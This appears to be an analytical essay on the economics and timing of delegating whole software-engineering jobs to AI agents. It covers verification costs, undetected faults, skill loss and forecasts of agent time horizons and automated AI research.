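The model also assumes that failed work is worthless, which is often too harsh. In GDPval, experts needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 to review an AI model's version. They preferred GPT-5's version to a human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the rest from scratch, using GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 times as fast. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this figure depends on how long repairs take. If they took no time, the same data would give a speed-up of 3.56.

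The truth is probably somewhere in between. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In the 40-hour example, if repairing failed work takes half as long as starting again, the agent can fail 27 percentage points more often on the whole job than on the pieces before splitting it up becomes the better choice. If repair takes a quarter as long, the agent can fail 55 points more often, and handing over the whole job is better even at the failure rates implied by the time-horizon curve.

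A checkout repair that adds the missing index but overlooks the tax lookups would be easy to finish. But a long job can also go wrong in its first hour, if the agent picks an unsuitable design and builds everything else on it. Splitting the job and checking each piece would expose that mistake early, a benefit the model doesn't include.

Another option is to send failed work back to the agent. Demirer and colleagues assume in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that people do this until the agent succeeds, and that they check only the last step of a chain. They give an example with three steps:

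| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the company chooses the cheaper option for each step separately, it does the first two by hand and delegates only the third, for a total cost of 35.4 units. If AI does all three in one go, it succeeds in only about 26% of attempts, but each attempt costs just the 4 units needed to check the last step, so the expected total is 15.6. The company should therefore delegate the second step even though AI is poor at it, because doing it by hand would interrupt the chain. This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success after a failure, but METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent often fails the same task every time.

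The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. People should do all four by hand if easy and hard steps alternate, but it is worth delegating the two easy steps if they are next to each other. In records of real business processes, the researchers found that the steps companies give to AI are next to each other far more often than expected by chance.

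The model also implies that companies may quite suddenly stop splitting work. A slightly better agent often changes nothing, because the old arrangement is still the cheapest. Once it becomes worthwhile to delegate a longer chain of steps, companies hand several more to the agent at once. A company's slow progress towards delegating whole goals is therefore weak evidence that its progress will stay slow.

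Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that the effort of specifying, checking and correcting grows in proportion to the job, which makes handing over the whole job less favourable. In the 40-hour example, the whole job would then take 2.5 hours to specify and five to check, the same as the ten pieces together. Handing it over whole would save only the three hours spent splitting it, and the agent would have to succeed more than 38% of the time for this to be worthwhile. In Liang's model, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but a job twice the size still takes about twice the effort.

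Automatic tests can do much of the checking, but somebody still has to specify what they should enforce. Liang's assumption therefore seems to fit a new product better, where each feature raises new questions about what customers should see. For a measured goal such as 300 milliseconds, the request stays about the same length however much code the agent has to change.

### Mistakes that get through

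The calculation so far assumes that the check catches every failure. In practice it misses some, and an engineer can reduce the recorded hours by checking less. To account for this, Lijo proposes a break-even figure, which is the time saved per job divided by the extra faults per job that get through. Suppose that handing over whole jobs saves ten hours per job but lets through five more faults per hundred jobs than splitting them would. Handing over the whole job is then worthwhile only if the average fault takes less than 200 hours to put right. A misplaced button takes far less, but a rounding error that overcharges every customer for a week could take more.

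Lijo also calculates how long checking is worthwhile. In one example, a fault takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. A person should then check until the chance of an undiscovered fault falls to about 0.85%. With a better agent they reach that point sooner, so the work takes less time but is just as likely to contain a fault. They should skip checking only if the agent's own error rate is below 0.85%.

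To show with 95% confidence that an agent is this good, a company must check 352 results and find no faults. It can do this for short, repetitive tasks. For 40-hour jobs that each take four hours to check, the checking would take 1,408 hours, and a web shop may not have 352 such jobs in a decade.

A second agent could check the work more cheaply, but its checks may be unreliable. Lijo gave an AI reviewer short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions stated the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the instructions said 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI checks can also create false confidence, because the checking model may share the first model's blind spots.

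Averages also obscure rare failures that do far more damage than the job is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, and their time estimates leave out the harm from such mistakes. At a 50% success rate, handing over the 40-hour job saves about seven hours compared with splitting it at 46%. If 3% of the failures were disasters that each lost 1,000 hours, and splitting would have prevented them, the expected loss would be 15 hours per job. But if only one step is dangerous, the shop could guard against it without splitting the whole job, by letting an agent do everything on a test copy and requiring a person's approval for the release.

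The person who decides how much to check an AI's work may not bear the consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker whose employer gains more from a success and loses more from a failure than the worker does. In the default settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and a moderately efficient worker who is bad at spotting AI errors does better by delegating without checking. This raises the worker's payoff from 2 to 3.1 but lowers the employer's from 6.75 to 4.9, even though nobody in the model is careless or misinformed. A small difference in the ability to check can also change a worker's best choice from careful checking to none. Engineers might therefore hand over whole jobs before doing so is in their company's interest.

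### The steps that stay slow

Even perfect agents would speed up a job only as far as the remaining human steps allow. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of the job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives the example of AI that does a fifth of a job 20 times as fast. The whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast, and it would be only 1.25 times as fast if the AI did its part instantly. If editing code takes a fifth of a 12-hour checkout repair, an agent that did only the editing, 20 times as fast, would cut the repair to 9.7 hours.

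An agent can save more time if it takes on more steps. If it also measures, finds the cause, chooses the fix and tests it, it might cover 80% of the job. At the same 20-fold speed, the repair would take 2.9 hours. The bottlenecks that make faster coding alone disappointing are therefore also a reason for companies to hand over whole goals. Some delays would remain. If a security team reviews changes only on Thursdays, finishing on Monday instead of Wednesday doesn't make the release any earlier.

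Adding more agents doesn't remove the limit, because it also applies when agents divide work among themselves. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents on shared coding tasks. Teams sped up most when the work divided into independent parts, and barely at all when each step depended on the one before. Even on the independent parts, the speed-up was well below the maximum that Amdahl's law allows.

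Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model every task is essential, so the scarcest task limits total output even if output from most other tasks is unlimited. They estimate that productivity growth in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. Most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving the machines that did the same ones. The estimate is preliminary and partly relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks companies automated and when.

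### New work for people

Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, but automation also creates work that did not exist before. Many weavers kept working after power looms arrived, but they now fixed the machines and coordinated several at once. In the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's framework, which Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, machines displace people from some tasks, while innovation creates new tasks that people do relatively better. For software engineers, the new tasks include building benchmarks for agents to work against and deciding which systems an agent may change.

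In theory, the new tasks may not make up for the old ones, and agents may take them over as well. The effect of agents on pay depends on which tasks they remove. Gans cites David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that removing the routine part of a job can raise wages and leave fewer people qualified for it, while removing the expert part can lower wages and let more people qualify. An engineer who no longer writes database queries but still decides whether a cache is safe has a more specialised job. If the agent also makes that decision and the engineer only confirms that the tests passed, many more people could do the work.

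The remaining tasks can also become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker with a fixed amount of time and several essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others with more care, and income can rise as long as some human bottleneck remains. They conclude that counting the tasks AI can do overstates how many people it will displace. The worker loses this protection once a company can automate the last bottleneck.

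### Who decides and who answers

The work left for people depends on which of the model's assumptions hold:

| Situation | Who splits the job | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to check and mistakes easy to undo | The agent | Choose the goal and set limits, such as a budget and what must not get worse |
| Results are slow to check | People, where a piece is easy to check | Choose the goal, inspect the pieces and build better tests |
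| A few mistakes would be very costly | The agent, up to the dangerous step | Choose the goal and approve that step, such as a release or a change to customer data |
| Agents do and check everything reliably | The agent | Choose the goal and answer for failures |

Choosing the goal remains in every row because even a perfect agent needs to know what the company wants. Jones (2026) makes the same point about research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where computers calculate almost instantly but people must decide what to calculate. An agent could suggest that the shop work on delivery charges instead of speed, and the owners might usually agree, but they would still decide whether profit or customer loyalty matters more.

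Responsibility for failures is partly a legal matter. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that providers' terms of service often set out who is responsible for what an agent produces. For high-impact actions, *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) separates the questions of who allowed the action, who judged the result reliable enough and who bears the consequences. At a small web shop, one engineer may fill all three roles. A larger company could use an agent's test results to decide whether routine work is reliable enough, while a manager remains responsible for that policy.

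A company can hand an agent a whole job and still keep someone accountable, just as it can hold a contractor responsible for a whole website without approving each line of code. But the engineer who signs off a release needs real control over the agent's work, or they mainly serve as someone to blame. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) argues that a reviewer must be able to see why an agent acted, interrupt it and reverse its changes.

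*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that only people should be allowed to accept changes into the shared code. This may achieve little, as the paper's own example shows. An agent writes a confident but wrong security report, a reviewer who trusts it too much approves the change, and after a breach it is hard to say who is liable. Human approval protects customers only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to recognise a bad change and reject it.

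### Losing the skill to check

Engineers may lose that knowledge if they stop doing small tasks. Catalini and colleagues call one version of the problem the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts by doing routine work, so automating it leaves fewer people who can check agents' work later. *Vibe Coding* warns that companies that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years.

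The best experimental evidence is a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Fifty-two developers did two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an engineer most needs to find an agent's mistakes.

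Some developers in the AI group learned more than others. Those who left the coding entirely to the assistant took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had it write the code and then made sure they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, the small difference in time suggests that a company could preserve much of the learning for little extra time. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that agents should be built to help developers keep learning while they work.

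The trial measured how well people learned something new in about half an hour. It didn't measure whether experienced engineers forget what they know, and surveys don't either. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill loss as a risk, but according to the paper, their answers don't establish any measurable change in ability.

Another reply is that engineers may no longer need some of the skills they lose. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that they broke down tasks less and reviewed less of other people's code when they worked with AI. The paper suggests that their work is shifting towards designing systems and directing agents, but it doesn't settle whether they still need to be good at breaking down tasks to direct agents well.

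How much this loss matters depends on how the company checks its agents' work. A company can confirm that checkout takes less than 300 milliseconds without anyone reading code, but an engineer has to understand how caches fail to notice that one could show a customer someone else's order. Many engineers learned this by repairing a cache. If companies want to hand over whole jobs and still catch such faults, they may have to give engineers some small tasks purely for practice, as airline pilots train for failures they seldom meet.

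## Forecasts of when agents will take whole goals

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of when ordinary companies will hand whole engineering jobs to agents. Most forecasts are about what agents will be able to do, and their milestones range from a longer time horizon to the automation of all work.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record then was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours in case progress had sped up. METR's staff had similar expectations. In a rough poll recorded on the prediction-market page *best metr time horizons in 2026*, ten or twelve of them gave, on average,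 a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32.

Then METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

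METR's November update put the time horizon of the strongest models near a working week, or 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) includes GPT-6 Astra among them. Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of the March guess. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow to only about 52 hours by 31 December.

Cotra seems to have been right in March about the pace but wrong about the level. Three doublings from 12 hours give 96 hours, and at 3.6 months each they would take from early February to the end of the year. But METR changed its tasks in between, and the uncertainty in its estimates of how long tasks take people could also explain most of the difference between 40 hours and 100.

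### What the other forecasts are about

Time horizons are hard to use for predicting when agents will take over engineering, because nobody knows how long a horizon they would need. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives this as a reason for trying other methods. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it defines as an AI that the leading AI company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its most bullish forecaster, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

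In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast two later milestones for the same group. The first is when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The second is when AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal in October 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028.

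Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects full automation much later.

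| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
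| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | By March 2028 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

All of these milestones demand more than the checkout job does. Even the Automated Coder is defined by whether a company would rather give up its engineers than its agents. No company has to make that choice, and one that would keep the agents could still do best with both. It could also start handing over measured goals much earlier. In the 40-hour example in the last section, that was already worthwhile at a success rate of about 32%, provided the result was quick to check.

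Erdil's date for full automation is the latest in the table, but we can learn little from it about software, because full automation presumably includes physical work. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. For 2027, Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop. Such an AI would have to pursue a distant goal in an unfamiliar setting for many hours, though success is usually clearer in a game than in work set by a manager.

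### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

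By that rule, OpenAI's AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031, since the target was 18 months away when the company restated it in September. OpenAI met its earlier target of a research intern by September 2026, but it defined the term and judged the result itself. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 looks less likely to come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance, and METR thought it unlikely that even Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

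The early predictions in *AI 2027* were also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. Its forecasting model then underestimated progress. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by as much as Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November.

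Greenblatt's expectations also moved both ways. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. In 2026, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of full research automation by the end of 2028 nearly doubled, from around 15%.

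Todd's scores favour people who expected fast progress, but they cover a period when progress was fast. Someone who always predicts rapid change would have scored well without knowing why it happened. The scores are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress is about to slow down, but a weaker reason to trust a particular date in 2027.

### Forty hours or three

If a horizon starts at *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to reach *H* hours is

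$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. From 40 hours, a month is just over two doublings away and a year is between five and six. The other plausible starting point is OpenAI's record of its own delegated work, where agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. Rounding that up to a 50% horizon of three hours and counting from 20 November 2026 gives these dates:

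| Starting horizon | Doubling time | 40 hours | A working month | A working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (benchmark) | 3.6 months | Reached | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours (benchmark) | 7 months | Reached | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3 hours (workplace) | 3.6 months | January 2028 | August 2028 | September 2029 |
| 3 hours (workplace) | 7 months | January 2029 | April 2030 | May 2032 |

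Starting the forecast from three-hour tasks instead of 40-hour ones delays every milestone by 13 months at the faster pace and 26 at the slower one. People who expect the same pace of progress may therefore forecast different dates only because they disagree about whether a benchmark or a company's log shows what agents can do now.

The checkout repair, a 12-hour job, also needs more than an even chance of success. On the curve used earlier, an agent completes four in five such jobs once its 50% horizon is about 96 hours. Starting from the benchmark figure, agents would reach that horizon in four and a half months at the faster pace (April 2027). Starting from the workplace figure, they would reach it in 18 months at the faster pace (May 2028) or 35 months at the slower one (October 2029). Even these dates may be too early, because the estimated 80% horizon at OpenAI barely moved between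 March and October.

The AI Futures Project's preferred method has the same weakness, although it doesn't use time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, putting the Automated Coder in May 2028.

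Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, because of METR's trial with developers. Using that value moves the forecast date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average, and using that value moves the date to autumn 2027. Different estimates of how much agents help engineers today can therefore account for two and a half years of disagreement on their own, and surveys and trials have measured that help badly.

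### Whether AI speeds up its own development

A constant doubling time assumes that progress will neither speed up nor slow down. Lifland and colleagues expect it to speed up, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. That estimate reflects a rise from about 15 points a year to about 29 on Anthropic's index, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, which would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

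Lifland and colleagues then projected several trends forward to estimate when AI researchers would become preferable to human ones. If "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, keeps improving linearly, the estimate is July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027, and the trend in how much staff say they have sped up gives mid-2028. Their full model, limited to the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7, gives February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could shift several of the dates together.

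Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but that finding doesn't cover the computing power used for experiments. If this explains much of the speedup, the speedup will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips at the same rate. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic cut parts of METR's report.

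Tadepalli also argues that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. This is a strong objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027. It matters less for engineering goals like fixing the slow checkout, because AI research involves a lot of software engineering.

The 3.6-month doubling time already includes any help AI has given so far, so only a further speed-up would bring the dates in the table forward. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach tasks as long as a working year in 16 months instead of 20 starting from the benchmark figure, and in 23 months instead of 34 starting from the workplace figure. The choice of starting point would then change the date by 7 months instead of 14.

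Cotra argued that agents might reach long projects sooner by splitting the work among themselves. In March, she thought agents' horizon was already over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. Redwood Research expects a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The Bun translation, which Sumner thought would take three engineers a year, suggests that this forecast isn't absurd, though one success can't establish a 50% success rate.

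Greenblatt's forecast for the 90% horizon is only hours or days. On the curve used earlier, a 50% horizon of two working years would imply a 90% horizon of almost a month. He is predicting agents that sometimes finish enormous projects but still fail one in ten of the jobs that take a person hours or days. Engineers could use such agents for a migration, where tests reject bad attempts, but would struggle to use them on a product whose requirements nobody has written down.

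### What could slow progress down

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the recent pace largely to reinforcement learning. Developers could quickly increase the share of their computing they used for reinforcement learning while that share was small. Once the share is large, the computing used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as their total computing. The analysis therefore predicts that doubling times will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It adds that growth in total computing can't last much beyond 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars.

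METR's November doubling time shows no such slowdown yet. The same analysis forecast that AI would double the pace of companies' research in early 2028, when models would have horizons of about six months. METR estimated nearly that much acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best measured horizons were about a week. But a reader commented on the analysis that 80% horizons had grown quickly up to o3 and then returned to their earlier, slower trend. METR describes the two trends as very similar, but OpenAI's workplace rates fit the reader's pattern. If the reader is right, agents will occasionally finish longer and longer jobs, but their reliability will improve more slowly.

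OpenAI also expects limits. It warns that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had grown too.

Progress could also slow because judgement tasks are hard to score in training. Lifland thinks a shortage of data would probably delay the Automated Coder somewhat, especially if developers can't rely on model-generated data. Halstead suggests that agents' reasoning and trustworthiness could become the limit as their technical skill grows. But Halstead also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tests used tasks with checkable results, so they don't fully rule out this problem. A shortage of training data for judgement would delay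 open goals much more than measured ones.

### When practice follows

The forecasts so far are about when a web shop could hand over its checkout to agents, not when it will. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt a great deal. This forecast is about what will happen in practice, but it includes no date that anyone could check.

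In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), similarly argues from experience with hardware that making a chip takes three months and a boat from China takes three weeks, however clever the software is. Such delays hardly apply to a web shop's code, where a change can reach customers within minutes. The nearest equivalents are security reviews, permissions and the days of real traffic needed to see whether a change worked. A company can shorten some of these.

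Some practitioners don't recognise the forecasts in their own work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and says "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel partly agrees, having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job, and thinks it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. So a forecast of rapid progress in AI research can be right even if an engineer outside that field notices little change.

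Engineers' impressions can also go out of date quickly. FutureSearch (2025) reports that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy expected coding agents to take much longer to develop than *AI 2027* did, and that he named the bottleneck as "Actually making it work". FutureSearch, which helped with that scenario's forecasts, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. By March 2026, Karpathy was describing how to give each agent a whole new piece of functionality.

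Companies can change almost as fast when managers push for it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in 27 months. If delegation of whole goals spread at that speed once agents could complete four in five checkout-sized jobs, a company whose managers pushed as hard would delegate most of its goals between mid-2029 and early 2032. Delegation could start sooner where results are easy to check. A company with old code, few tests and no adoption target from its managers would probably take longer, and nobody has published a forecast for companies like that.
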